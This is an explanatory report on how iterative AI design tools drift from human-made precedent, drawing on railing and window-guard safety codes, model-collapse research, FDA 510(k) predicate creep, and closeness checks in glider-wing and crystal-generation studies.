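# Keeping AI design tools anchored to human-made designs over many rounds

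## Why human designs serve as an anchor and how later rounds move it

AI design tools propose objects, such as brackets, floor plans, molecules or railings, and search for versions that score well on an objective. An engineer writes the objective, which might be to use less steel, weigh less or carry a given load. But people need many things from an object that the engineer never writes down. A railing must stop a toddler from slipping through it, and an engineer who has only ever seen railings that do so may not think to include that requirement. An unstated constraint is a need like this one, which existing designs meet but no objective or test includes.

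One defense is to keep the tool close to designs that people have already made and lived with. The human corpus is the original collection of these designs, before any generated ones were added. It works as an anchor because a tool with no information about toddlers will still protect them if it stays close to railings that toddlers cannot get through. But clients build the accepted AI designs, archives store them with the older ones, and the next version of the tool learns from the mixture. Each round therefore slightly changes what it means to stay close to existing designs.

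### What existing designs carry

The height of a window guard shows how much knowledge about people an ordinary dimension can contain. English guidance generally recommends guarding 800 mm high, but 1100 mm at some upper-floor windows. The Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, traced both heights to human body measurements in *A study of the effectiveness of guarding to prevent falls* (2025). The center of mass of a man at the 99th percentile of height, wearing shoes, is 1093 mm above the floor, so an 1100 mm guard keeps practically every adult from tipping over it. The 800 mm height is based on children. It is above the average child's elbow up to the age of eight, which makes climbing harder, and low enough that most small children can see out without climbing. It keeps fewer than 1% of adults from tipping over.

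A drawing of the window shows none of this. The regulator took up the question because an interest group wanted lower guards to improve how buildings look, and a program that minimizes material would also tend to lower them. Accident statistics would not have stopped the group or the program, since the researchers found no study comparing falls at different guard heights.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) makes the general argument that where people have been acting for a while, the surroundings already reflect what they want. In its main example, a robot is told to cross a room to a purple door, but the instruction doesn't mention the vase in the middle. A person has been walking around the room and the vase is still intact. A careless walker would probably have broken it, so she must have cared about it. The paper's algorithm considers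 many possible sets of preferences and picks the one that makes the observed room most likely. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) uses the same premise in a Minecraft world, where a human player improves the surroundings for an extended period before the designer decides whether to add an AI agent.

The algorithm worked in four small simulated worlds and failed in a fifth, where the vase stood far from any route the person would have taken. An unbroken vase there is no evidence that the person cared about it, so the robot walked straight through it. A cruder rule, which penalized any departure from the starting state, kept the robot clear of the vase without inferring why it was there. This is an argument for closeness over inference, because a copied dimension protects the toddler even if nobody can reconstruct the reason for it. But the rule also made the robot break a toy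 train to hold it still and leave apples on the tree when the owner wanted them picked. It protected the vase only because Shah and colleagues had put "number of broken vases" on a hand-written list of features, and any closeness check is similarly limited to what somebody chose to measure.

AI alignment researchers call a narrow boundary around known good examples a conservative concept, and they often explain it with a burrito. Suppose a machine must make a burrito that is safe to eat, and it learns from five burritos and five other objects. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may well admit a burrito laced with botulinum toxin, since no example ruled that out. Adding a burrito with botulinum to the negative examples would still not rule out ricin or radioactive iodine. A conservative concept is a fairly simple rule that fits all five burritos and admits as little else as possible.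 It has to admit something else, or the machine could never make a sixth burrito, but researchers hope it excludes the poisons because none of the five contained any.

According to the same literature, a strong enough search may find a dangerous case inside the boundary, however tightly it is drawn. Railings are an example. The International Code Council's *Final Report of the CTC* (2008) sets out rules from the American model building codes, which limit most railing openings to 4 inches. The same rules allow openings of almost 21 inches (533 mm) beside mechanical equipment and in parts of factories and warehouses closed to the public. Railings with these wider openings are lawful and made by people, so they belong in any representative collection of human designs. If the data does not record who uses the space, a search for the lightest railing "like the existing ones" will end up with one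 of them.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why moving far from ordinary cases is dangerous. A score can track what people want in typical cases but stop tracking it at the extremes, where hard optimization leads. Some remedies soften the search, such as the quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted distribution. Demski and Garrabrant leave open where trusted distributions come from. In design work the obvious candidate is the human corpus, so it is a problem if that corpus shifts.

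### One round, step by step

A round is one cycle of learning, proposing and accepting. It runs like this:

1. The tool fits a model to the current body of designs.
2. It proposes new designs and searches among them for high scores on the objective.
3. A check measures how far each proposal lies from the reference set, meaning the designs that currently count as precedent, and rejects those that lie too far out.
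4. An engineer, a client or an automatic test accepts some of the remaining proposals.
5. The accepted designs join the corpus.

The anchor stays in place until the fifth step, which moves it in two ways. First, the next model learns from a corpus that includes the new designs, which changes the starting point for its proposals. Second, if the reference set is a rolling one that takes in newly accepted designs, the next closeness check compares proposals with a different set of designs. A developer who freezes the reference set but trains on everything prevents only the second change.

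Steps 2 and 4 determine the direction of the movement. If high-scoring designs tend to have thinner walls or wider gaps than the reference set, the accepted designs will too, on average, even when each one passes the check and nobody makes a mistake.

### A railing whose gaps widen

In a hypothetical example, the gaps between railing bars in the human corpus average 80 mm, with a standard deviation of 5 mm. Wider gaps save material, which the objective rewards. A small child can get through a 100 mm gap, but no objective or test accounts for this. In each round, the accepted designs have gaps that average 5 mm wider than the current reference mean, and the standard deviation stays at 5 mm. The tool uses the "replace" method, so each round trains only on the newest accepted designs and measures closeness to them.

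After k rounds the average gap is 80 + 5k mm. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the share of dangerous railings follows from the average:

| Round | Average gap of new designs | Share with gaps of 100 mm or more |
|---|---|---|
| Human corpus | 80 mm | 0.003% |
| 1 | 85 mm | 0.1% |
| 2 | 90 mm | 2% |
| 3 | 95 mm | 16% |
| 4 | 100 mm | 50% |

The average gap in the new railings reaches 100 mm in round 4, but by round 3 about one railing in six already has gaps wide enough for a child to fit through. The closeness check flags nothing in any round, because each step of 5 mm is only one standard deviation, and one railing in six in the human corpus is at least that far above the average. In round 4 the new designs are still one standard deviation from their reference, but they are four standard deviations from the human average. Only about one human railing in 32,000 would be expected to be that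 far above it.

Modest search can produce a step of that size. If proposals scatter around the reference mean in a bell curve, keeping only the widest 38% raises the average by 5 mm.

This result depends heavily on the spread staying fixed, though. Keeping only the widest 38% also narrows the variation among the designs that remain, to a little under 3 mm. If the next round's proposals inherited that narrower spread, each step would be smaller than the last and the average would stall near 91 mm, short of the danger. The example therefore assumes a tool with a steady supply of fresh variation, from random settings, new sites or a deliberate search for novelty. People seem to want design tools to behave this way, but a tool that only recombined its own accepted outputs would drift less far.

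The 100 mm limit comes from real building guidance. The Scottish Government's *Building Standards technical handbook 2017* (2017) says that openings in a protective barrier should stop a sphere 100 mm in diameter, so that a child cannot pass through. LABC (2022), the body for local-authority building inspectors in England and Wales, describes the same sphere in England's guidance for buildings where children under five may be present. The American limit is 4 inches, or 102 mm. A real tool can and should test for this number directly, but the railing here stands in for needs that no code covers yet.

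Railing gaps in the United States were such a need not long ago. Two elevator engineers, Filippone and Koshak, recount in *Solutions Needed to Ensure Children's Safety* that the Uniform Building Code lowered the limit from 6 inches to 4 inches in 1990, and that two other model codes followed in 1997. Elliott Stephenson, the engineer who campaigned for the change, had collected data on which gaps children fit through. He found that virtually every child under six can pass completely through a 6-inch gap. About half of children between 13 and 18 months can pass through a 5-inch gap, and almost no child aged one or older can pass through a 4-inch gap.

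A corpus of American designs from 1985 could have included plenty of legal railings that a five-year-old could slip through, and staying close to it would have preserved the hazard. Old railings also remain in use after the rules change. The International Code Council's *Climbable Guards Area of Study* (2005) cites a study of children in Dallas who fell from apartment balconies and windows. Among the falls with detailed records, 11 (65%) involved the spacing between railings and 5 (29%) involved a child climbing over, though the council noted that the figures lacked detail on the type of railing. The anchor reflects only what its makers had learned by the time they built it, and people keep learning, which is one reason to update the reference set.

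### Sampling drift and selection drift

Sampling drift moves a corpus through random error when a model learns from a finite sample of its own outputs. Selection drift moves it in one direction because the search keeps favoring designs that score better. Selection drift is more worrying, but most of the published theory is about sampling drift.

Sampling drift became widely known through a 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They defined model collapse as a degenerative process in which one generation of models produces outputs that pollute the next generation's training data. In early collapse, a model loses the rare cases in the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, its outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often vary much less. They traced the process to errors that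 come mainly from finite samples, but also from models too limited to represent the data and from imperfect training procedures.

Their central theorem describes a simple loop that estimates the mean and variance of some data, draws a fixed number of new points from a bell curve with those values, and then repeats this using only the new points. With probability 1 the variance shrinks to zero, while the expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit. This happens even though no step favors some points over others.

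Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text and then retrained it over several generations on text from its predecessors. Performance on the original text fell, but only slightly when each generation also received a random 10% of the original data. In the run they printed, the fifth-generation model continued a prompt about medieval church building with a fragment about translation into more than 100 languages. The theorem and the worst experimental results apply to loops in which each generation's data replaces the earlier data. Later work has bounded the error for loops that keep all their earlier data.

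Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, separates the two processes most clearly. The paper models text from n-gram models, which choose each word by counting what followed the previous few words in the corpus. With no filter on what enters the corpus, a rare form's expected frequency stays the same from one generation to the next, and its actual frequency changes only by chance. If M newly generated words replace a fraction α of the corpus, the frequency μ of a form changes with variance α²μ(1 − μ)/M. A batch contains no instance of the form with probability (1 − μ)^M, and if each batch replaces the whole corpus, the form is then lost permanently.

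Sampling drift can also hurt a design corpus by removing features that meet needs only a few designs serve. Suppose one railing in a hundred has a second, lower handrail for children. With 100 new designs a round under replace, the chance that the feature disappears in the first round alone is 37%. With 1,000 new designs, it is about 1 in 23,000, so larger samples prevent most of this loss.

For gap width, by contrast, selection has a much larger effect than random error. The average of 100 railings with a standard deviation of 5 mm typically misses its target by 0.5 mm, as often toward safety as away from it. Over four rounds these errors add up to about 1 mm, while selection moves the average by 20 mm. If the standard deviation stayed at 5 mm, it would take some 1,600 rounds before random error typically reached 20 mm. Increasing the number of designs per round from 100 to 10,000 cuts the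 random error to a tenth but leaves the selection step at 5 mm.

Selection is harmful here because of what the objective leaves out. In the model Riis analyzes, selecting for quality, correctness or novelty at publication can help the corpus keep structure it would otherwise lose. In a ten-generation demonstration on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, unfiltered recycling gradually removed rare word sequences and made the text more generic. A filter that kept only text the model could continue without reaching a word sequence it had no precedent for preserved longer sequences, but the text became more repetitive. For railings, a filter that rewarded child safety would presumably keep the gaps as they are, while one that rewards saving steel changes them.

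A tool could therefore avoid model collapse and still produce railings that children fall through. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes collapse as performance that degrades as synthetic data builds up, while Shumailov and colleagues describe it as a loss of information about the original distribution. In round 4 of the example, the railings are well formed, as varied as ever, and better than the human ones by the tool's own objective, so anyone monitoring for falling scores or shrinking variety would see nothing wrong. The definition from Shumailov and colleagues comes closer to the problem, since the output has moved far from the original designs, but noticing that requires somebody to have kept those designs.

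### What evidence exists for design data

No published experiment appears to have run a design tool for many rounds on a human-made engineering corpus while tracking an unstated constraint. The theorems concern bell curves, simple discrete distributions and n-gram models, and the experiments that Xie and Hu review use mostly text and images. Even for text and images, the direction of drift is a fairly new subject. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) examines it separately from speed, in a population of models that learn from a shared pool of text. Protein, molecule and materials design come closer to such an experiment, because laboratories in those fields feed generated candidates back into the next round, but the loops tend to be short and the laboratories test only the properties they set out to test.

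Human precedent has also moved without any AI involved. One example is the space between the two doors of a home elevator, the outer one on the landing and the inner one on the car. A child standing there when the car moves can be crushed. Filippone and Koshak traced the permitted dimensions through successive editions of the American elevator code. The sill behind a swinging landing door could be 4 inches deep in 1921, 1 inch in 1931 and half an inch in 1937. For private homes, the limit then rose to 2 inches in 1953 and 3 inches in 1981, six times the 1937 figure. The clearance between the doors rose from 4 inches to 5. Filippone and Koshak looked for a documented reason for the deeper sill and found none.

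No reason was recorded for the change, so it could have come from cost, convenience or oversight, and it is weak evidence for selection drift. It is better evidence that a safety limit can loosen over decades even when experts are in charge of it. The method of measurement loosened too. When folding car doors arrived in the 1990s, manufacturers recommended measuring the clearance to the peaks of the folds. In one case that clearance was less than 5 inches, but the valleys between the folds were more than 7 inches from the landing door, and a three-year-old boy caught there suffered permanent brain damage. According to the International Code Council, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission knew of nine incidents with one such product, including five fatal entrapments between the doors. The 2016 edition of the elevator code limits the space to less than 4 inches.

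## Medical devices approved by comparison with earlier devices

The record of how limits loosened is much fuller for medical devices than for the American elevator code. Since 1976 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has let makers sell most moderate-risk devices once they show that the device resembles one already on the market, and every device that passes can serve as the comparison for a later one. People designed and judged these devices, so the record is only indirect evidence about AI tools. But it covers decades of accepted designs becoming precedents, and researchers can trace many devices back through the earlier ones they were compared with.

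### How clearance by comparison works

Before 1976, most medical devices in the United States went on sale without review. That year Congress passed a law that sorted devices into three classes by risk and created two main routes to market. Under premarket approval, meant for the riskiest devices, the maker must show directly that the device is safe and effective, generally with a clinical trial. Under the other route, called 510(k) after a section of the statute, the maker shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, known as the predicate.

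The FDA's draft guidance *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023) restates the legal test. The new device must have the same intended use as its predicate. It must also have the same technological characteristics, such as materials, design and energy source, or the maker must show that any significant differences raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

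A 510(k) review is much quicker than a full premarket approval. In fiscal year 2006, the average review took 54 days for a 510(k) submission and 283 days for a premarket approval, according to *Left to Their Own Devices* (Hines, Lurie and colleagues, 2010). Only 10–15% of 510(k) submissions contained any clinical data.

Under the 1976 law, the FDA compared new devices with types already on sale when the law passed, so the reference was frozen. A new device that matched none of them faced premarket approval or a slow reclassification, and either would have put enormous demands on the agency as technology changed. So, according to the Institute of Medicine's *The 510(k) Clearance Process* (2011), the FDA also accepted comparisons with devices it had cleared after 1976. Congress wrote this practice into law in 1990. According to the House report, the standard would now "evolve slowly as the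 prevailing level on the market changes" and would no longer depend only on pre-1976 devices. Lawmakers deliberately replaced the frozen reference with a rolling one, and they seem to have expected the devices used for comparison to improve over time.

The law does not guarantee that direction, though. A maker may pick any eligible predicate, including one well below the current state of the art, and the FDA cannot choose a different one for the maker. A device stays eligible unless the FDA takes it off the market or a court finds it adulterated or misbranded. Companies carry out most recalls voluntarily, so a recalled device usually remains a lawful predicate. The FDA estimated that 29% of the devices it had cleared either never reached the market or had since left it, and makers may cite those too.

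### Surgical meshes and their ancestors

Surgical mesh is a sheet of material that surgeons implant to repair soft tissue, for example in a hernia. Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, started with all 77 meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 through 2015. They looked up the predicates each one named, then the predicates of those devices, and so on as far back as the FDA's website allowed. Three of the 77 named no predicate. They found 771 links among 477 meshes.

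A typical new mesh named a single predicate, but that predicate had a median of 33 ancestors behind it, spread over about seven generations, and one mesh had 165. The immediate predicates had entered the market only 4.5 years earlier on average, and just one new mesh cited a pre-1976 device directly. The old meshes remained eligible, but makers had almost stopped comparing new ones with them, so keeping an original design available did little to keep it in use as a reference.

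*Does the 510(k) Program Need Predicate Modernization?* (Shapiro, 2019), a law firm blog post that defends the system, explains that citing an up-to-date predicate lets a maker take advantage of the FDA's earlier clearances and submit less data. In a sample of 400 clearances across all kinds of device, Shapiro found a median predicate age of four years and four months, close to the figure for mesh.

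Zargar and Carr report that 97% of the devices in the mesh ancestry descend from six meshes sold before 1976, one of which, Mersilene Mesh, has 183 descendants. They could trace 52 of the 74 new meshes with known predicates (70%) to a pre-1976 device. The others could be traced only as far as a device with missing paperwork. More than half of the 52 were connected to a pre-1976 mesh by at least one path of two or three steps, which leaves less room for drift than seven generations would suggest.

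The founders and their most influential descendants had little published evidence. Eleven meshes had more than 100 descendants each. Two predate the law, six have no summary in the FDA's database, and the other three have summaries that mention bench tests without detailed results. The database has no clinical data for any of the eleven.

Three meshes in the ancestry were later recalled for design or material flaws that caused serious, irreversible harm. They make up less than 1% of the devices in the network, but 12 of the 74 new meshes (16%) descend from at least one of them, and five descend from all three. The recalled meshes had been on sale for three to five years before their recalls, about as long as the average gap between a mesh and its predicate, so a flawed design had time to become a predicate for new meshes before it was recalled. An AI design tool could make this problem much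 worse, because its rounds don't have to wait for products to reach users. At one round a month, it would complete 60 rounds in five years.

Zargar and Carr did not examine whether the 12 descendants share the flaws of their recalled ancestors, or whether any of the 12 injured a patient. A maker may have copied the fabric and left out the faulty part. But recalls probably understate the problem, since companies often stop selling a flawed mesh without recalling it.

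### Predicate creep

Critics use the term "predicate creep" for the cumulative change that occurs when each device is substantially equivalent to the one before it but the last is quite unlike the first. Hines and colleagues describe a chain of three diagnostic products. In 1995 the FDA cleared the Remedi HS system, which tests for illicit drugs. In 2005 it cleared BioPlex 2200 as equivalent to the drug test. BioPlex is software that helps diagnose autoimmune disorders by matching a patient's test results against a database. In 2008 the FDA cleared the Pathwork Tissue of Origin Test as equivalent to BioPlex. Pathwork compares gene activity in a tumor of unknown origin with the patterns of 15 common tumors. All three products use a computer program to compare a sample with a database, and the FDA accepted that similarity as enough to link a drug test to a cancer test in two steps.

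Their account of the Menaflex, a collagen implant for damaged knee cartilage, involves a much shorter chain. A two-year randomized trial had failed to show a benefit on any of its three main clinical measures. The company then applied through 510(k), arguing that the implant was a surgical mesh and that the FDA should judge it by bench tests such as tensile strength. One FDA reviewer objected that none of the earlier meshes used for comparison went into a weight-bearing joint. The agency turned down the first two submissions and cleared the third in December 2008. Less than a year later, it published a report criticizing its own handling of the case, including how it responded to pressure from the company and the company's supporters in Congress.

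This problem resembles the one with the wide-gapped railings beside factory equipment. The predicate devices were lawful and made by people, but the comparison with them didn't account for where the new device would go. The company also got three attempts at the same check. A check that can be retried is weaker than its pass rate suggests, and a design tool can retry thousands of times.

A new device can also borrow each of its features from a different predecessor. The best-known case is a metal-on-metal hip implant, the DePuy ASR XL. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced its ancestry over five decades. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) summarizes the case: the implant combined three characteristics, which the maker compared with different predicates. The combination was new, and it reached patients without clinical testing.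 The implant was later recalled because it shed particles. Clearance by comparison had long been normal for hip devices. *Improving the Postmarket Surveillance of Total Joint Arthroplasty Devices* counts 701 cleared through 510(k) between 1976 and 1995, against 34 that went through premarket approval.

Railings could fail in the same way. A plain guard 800 mm high is hard for a small child to climb, and horizontal bars are common on garden fences. A window guard that combined that height with horizontal bars would have precedent for both features, so a closeness check that examines one feature at a time would pass it, even though a small child could climb the bars.

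The FDA now rejects "split" predicates, in which a maker takes the intended use from one device and the technology from another. Its 2023 draft still allows a maker to combine features from several predicates that share an intended use. There is some reason to worry about this, because an internal FDA analysis cited by the Institute of Medicine found more adverse-event reports for devices that named more than five predicates.

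Large leaps do not always end badly. Lefkovich and Rothenberg mapped the ancestry of the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot that the FDA cleared in 2009, and found 50 devices under 15 product codes, which the FDA uses to group devices of the same type. The ancestors include freezing probes, ultrasonic cutting tools and a surgical sponge. The robot combined the functions of several lines of simpler instruments that had developed separately. Lefkovich and Rothenberg suggest that a company could even seek clearance for intermediate "step" devices it does not want to sell, just to use them as predicates for a "leap."

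They don't present any of this as proof of danger. The da Vinci line had been on the market for more than 15 years without what they consider a major recall, though the Si alone had 24 Class II recalls, the FDA's middle grade. They also argue that a system with no creep would allow no innovation. A change of product code may reflect an administrative decision instead of a new technology, so someone still has to examine the cases their method flags.

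Pai (2021), in *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States*, measured how similar devices are to their predicates. Pai took 2,721 devices cleared in 2020, plus their ancestors, and compared each device's written description and intended use with those of its predicate, scoring them from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (identical text). Average scores have changed little since 2003, and Pai suggests that the standard for equivalence has not changed either. That may be true, but it is not evidence against drift. In the railing example, each round also changed the design by the same modest amount, and the gaps still became wide enough for a child to fit through.

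One family of devices in Pai's data fits this worry. Every marketed device for delivering nitric oxide to patients descends from a single device that had a Class II recall for design flaws. An early member of the family has 11 direct descendants. The four oldest have similarity scores of 0.70 or more when compared with it, and the seven newer ones have scores of 0.34 or less. The devices could have moved away from their predicate, or the companies could have started writing their summaries differently, and we can't tell which from the text alone.

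### Whether recalls run in families

If flaws pass from predicate to descendant, devices with recalled predicates should have more recalls themselves. Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues tested this in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), using Class I recalls, the FDA's most serious kind, which indicate a high probability of harm or death. They found 156 devices with 510(k) clearance that had such a recall between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates they could identify, 56 (44%) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall. They also found that devices authorized using predicates with Class I recalls had 6.4 times the risk of a later Class I recall compared with matched controls (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4). Kadakia told Medical Xpress (2023) that the use of recalled predicates is a loophole, and that closing it would take an act of Congress.

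The association is strong, but an inherited flaw is only one explanation for it. Some kinds of device are hard to make safe, and a new device of that kind will cite an older one. Insulin pumps, for example, had eight Class I recalls and more complaints than any other type in Pai's data, yet the descriptions of the recalled pumps had little in common with those of the pumps still on sale. Matching can reduce this problem but not remove it.

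In a larger study, *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, Everhart, Sen and colleagues (2023) examined 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, 11.4% had had a Class I or Class II recall. About 6% of the devices cited a predicate with an ongoing recall. The 0.8% that cited three or more such predicates had a recall probability 9.3 percentage points higher than devices that cited none. Devices that cited more predicates of any kind also had more recalls, which agrees with the FDA's internal analysis. The 44% that Kadakia and colleagues found is much higher than 6% partly because they began with devices that had already failed badly.

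Defenders of 510(k) argue that comparison suits devices of moderate risk, where most changes are small and a trial for each would slow down useful improvements. Recall rates give them some support. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 28,556 devices and found that 97% of those recalled had come through 510(k), as expected, since most devices take that route. But the hazard of recall was 2.7 times as high for devices with full premarket approval as for 510(k) devices, and the hazard of a high-risk recall was 7.3 times as high. Devices that need full approval are riskier to begin with, so this does not show that comparison is the safer method, but it does show that clinical trials did not prevent all serious failures. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found that of 3,194 plastic surgery devices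 with 510(k) clearance, 6.2% had recalls and only 0.3% had Class I recalls.

Zargar and Carr nonetheless want the FDA to abandon the method, at least for implants like mesh, and to require clinical data. The two sides disagree more about whether anyone catches a bad change before others copy it than about whether precedent shifts. The mesh data suggest that bad changes to implants are often caught too late, since implants may fail only after years in the body. The defenders have a much better case for devices whose faults show up in the first week of use. Nobody has compared similar devices under a rolling and a frozen reference.

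### Newer predicates or older ones

In 2018 the FDA proposed that device makers compare new devices with more recent predicates, which is the opposite of keeping a fixed original anchor. About 20% of recent clearances had relied on a predicate more than ten years old, and the agency worried that such devices might not reflect newer safety features and performance standards. It considered publishing a list of devices cleared by comparison with older predicates, to encourage makers to cite modern ones.

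Shapiro objected that some old designs are still good ones. The oldest predicate in his sample dated from 1982 and supported a plate-and-screw system for hip fractures. The maker had obtained clearance for the system in 2014 but had to recall it because screw heads were breaking off. It then redesigned the screw and cited its own 1982 hip screw in support. Tests showed that the new screw was significantly stronger than the predicate and that its head no longer broke off. The old design helped to fix a recent mistake, as one would hope a frozen reference would.

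Recall statistics weakly support the same conclusion. Everhart and colleagues found that the probability of a recall fell by 0.78 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in the age of a device's newest predicate. This may only be because slow-changing products, such as bone screws, both cite older predicates and fail less often. Still, the finding doesn't support the idea that newer predicates are safer in themselves.

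By 2023 the FDA had changed its position on the age of predicates. Its draft guidance acknowledges that an older implant may have long-term safety data, while recent software may have better protection against cyberattacks. It recommends choosing a predicate that was tested with well-established methods, has performed as expected in use, and has no unresolved safety problem or design-related recall. These early versions of rules for deciding which designs to trust are optional, and a maker with no better predicate may explain how the new device addresses the old one's faults.

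Comparing new devices directly with those of 1976 would not have guaranteed safety either. The law let the 1976 devices stay on the market because they were already there, and the Institute of Medicine notes that a 510(k) review may compare a new device with one whose safety nobody ever assessed. Mersilene Mesh had been used for years, which is informative if surgeons noticed and reported problems. A frozen reference would have preserved what they had learned by then, along with any faults they had missed.

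The predicate guidance was still a draft in fiscal year 2026. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts it on the "Under Construction" list, along with planned guidance on the evidence needed for implants. The agency intends to develop the documents on that list as resources permit, according to the accompanying page, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*. The consultancy Emergo by UL (2025) shows the guidance on the same list a year earlier. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027 include final guidance on AI-enabled devices and on surgical robots, and a first draft on generative AI.

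## Comparing every new design with a frozen reference set

The FDA found a frozen reference too much work to keep, but keeping one for an AI design tool takes little work. The developer stores the human corpus once, and a program compares each later proposal with it, whatever the tool has produced since. In the railing example, this holds the average gap at 85 mm for as many rounds as the tool runs. How well it works for real designs depends on how the program measures closeness and on what happens to designs that are far from the corpus.

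### Four ways to measure and enforce closeness

A nearest-neighbor check compares a new design with the most similar ones in the reference set. The program describes each design by a list of numbers, such as gap width, bar thickness and height, and divides each number by its usual spread so that no measurement dominates because of its units. It then averages the distance to, say, the 20 nearest reference designs and rejects the new design if that average exceeds a cutoff. To choose the cutoff, a developer can calculate the same average for ordinary designs held back from the reference set. A cutoff at the 95th percentile of those averages would reject about one ordinary design in 20.

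A density estimate is a smooth curve or generative model, fitted to the reference set, that assigns a probability to every possible design. The program rejects designs whose probability is too low. Nearest-neighbor distance is a rough version of this, since neighbors lie closer together where designs are common. A fitted model can handle much more detailed descriptions, such as every pixel of a floor plan, but then the check depends on how well the model fits.

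A divergence penalty applies to the whole range of designs a tool proposes, and is usually based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference model. If the tool proposes design x with probability P(x) and the reference model does so with probability Q(x), the divergence is the sum over all designs of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero when both give every design the same probability, and large when the tool often proposes designs the reference model almost never would. Training maximizes the tool's average score minus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

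Conservative scoring changes the score that a design tool tries to maximize. Many tools replace a slow physical test with a surrogate, a model that predicts the test's result from past examples. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods that search for better designs using only a fixed data set. The simplest method trains a neural network on the data and then repeatedly adjusts a design to raise its predicted score. But the predictions are least reliable where there is no data, so the search tends to end at a design whose predicted score is too high. Many methods therefore favor designs that score well and resemble the data. One family, called conservative objective models, penalizes high predictions for unfamiliar designs.

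This caution suits a tool that never gets new test results. Kim and colleagues point out that methods that can test new designs have a reason to favor uncertain ones, because the model learns more from them than from familiar designs. The developer of a tool that learns from each of many rounds may therefore have to choose between having it learn quickly and keeping it close to precedent.

A cutoff rejects every design beyond a set distance from the reference set. A penalty or a conservative score only lowers a design's score, so a design at any distance can still be accepted if its score was high enough to begin with.

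### A glider-wing search with a frozen cutoff

In *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025, revised 2026), Fath Lipaei, Ghaemi and Sabzikari combined a nearest-neighbor cutoff with conservative scoring. They ran 150,000 simulations of glider wings in Tornado, a fast airflow program that ignores viscosity. They trained five small neural networks on 73,000 of these simulations and averaged the networks' predictions. They used another 15,000 simulations to set error margins wide enough to contain all 14 quantities used in the search 95% of the time.

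The same 15,000 simulations set the distance cutoff. The program described each wing and flight condition with 12 numbers and averaged its distance to the 20 nearest training examples. The median of these averages was 1.195, and the 95th percentile, 1.381, became the cutoff. The researchers froze the networks, margins and cutoff before searching.

The search covered 16,384 wing shapes at three speeds each. A wing passed only if it met all the requirements at every speed:

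- It had to lie within the distance cutoff.
- Its lift had to stay within 5% of the aircraft's weight across the whole error margin.
- Three measures of stability and damping had to have the right sign.
- Two of the loads where the wing joins the body had to stay below set limits.

This left 2,998 wings. The program ranked them by pessimistic estimates of drag, bending load and directional stability, so wings with uncertain predictions ranked lower. For 198 of them, no other wing was better on all three measures. Fath Lipaei and colleagues settled on 20 wings before running 60 new simulations, one for each wing at each speed. In 58 of the 60, all 14 quantities fell inside the predicted intervals. In the other two, both at the lowest speed, drag exceeded the upper bound by less than 2%. The wings met every requirement in all 60 runs.

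The distance cutoff contributed little to this success. Without it, 3,077 wings would have passed instead of 2,998. The error margins had a much larger effect, because 9,409 wings would have passed on the average predictions alone. The cutoff is more useful when the margins themselves are wrong. In a separate test on 12,000 deliberately extreme simulations, the standard margins contained all 14 quantities only 74% of the time, and about 60% of those simulations lay beyond the cutoff.

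The search still went to the edges of the data. Spans in the database range from 10 m to 20 m. The selected wing with the least drag has a span of 19.86 m, and the one with the least bending load has a span of 10.26 m. Long wings do reduce drag, so this is not an error, but it shows that a search can reach the extremes of the data without leaving the reference region.

The study covers a single round, since nobody added the selected wings to the data and searched again. Its reference set also contains no human-made designs, only 150,000 combinations of dimensions within chosen ranges, which nobody built or flew. If a new wing is close to them, the surrogate probably predicts Tornado's output for it well, but the wing may still fail from fatigue or flutter, which Tornado does not calculate. The proportions of real gliders would reflect some of what Tornado leaves out, because wings that broke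 or fluttered would have fallen out of use.

### A crystal generator with a weakening penalty

Hsu, Bansil and Yan (2026) used a divergence penalty over many more rounds in *Symmetry- and Property-Aware Crystal Generation with Reinforcement Learning for Inverse Materials Design*. They started with a generator already trained on a public database of crystal structures. They then trained it for 120 rounds on its own best-scoring outputs, once to find crystals with a particular electrical response and once to find efficient solar absorbers. The penalty compares the changing generator with a frozen copy of the original, so the anchor stays in place throughout.

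The pull toward that anchor weakens, however. The coefficient β starts at 0.025 and falls with each update, reaching half that value after 150. The program also multiplies the penalty by 1.1 minus the crystal's reward, which runs from 0 to 1, so this weight ranges from 1.1 for a crystal with no reward to 0.1 for one with a perfect reward. After 150 updates, the pull on a crystal with a perfect reward is 1/22 of the initial pull on one with no reward.

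The generator's output changed considerably, as Hsu and colleagues intended. In the solar task, the share of crystals in the target region rose from 11% in the first ten rounds to 32% in the last ten, and the number of chemical elements used fell from 53 to 46. To keep the search broad, the program also mixed in 10–15% of the original distribution of symmetry classes each round, which resembles keeping a fixed share of human-made designs.

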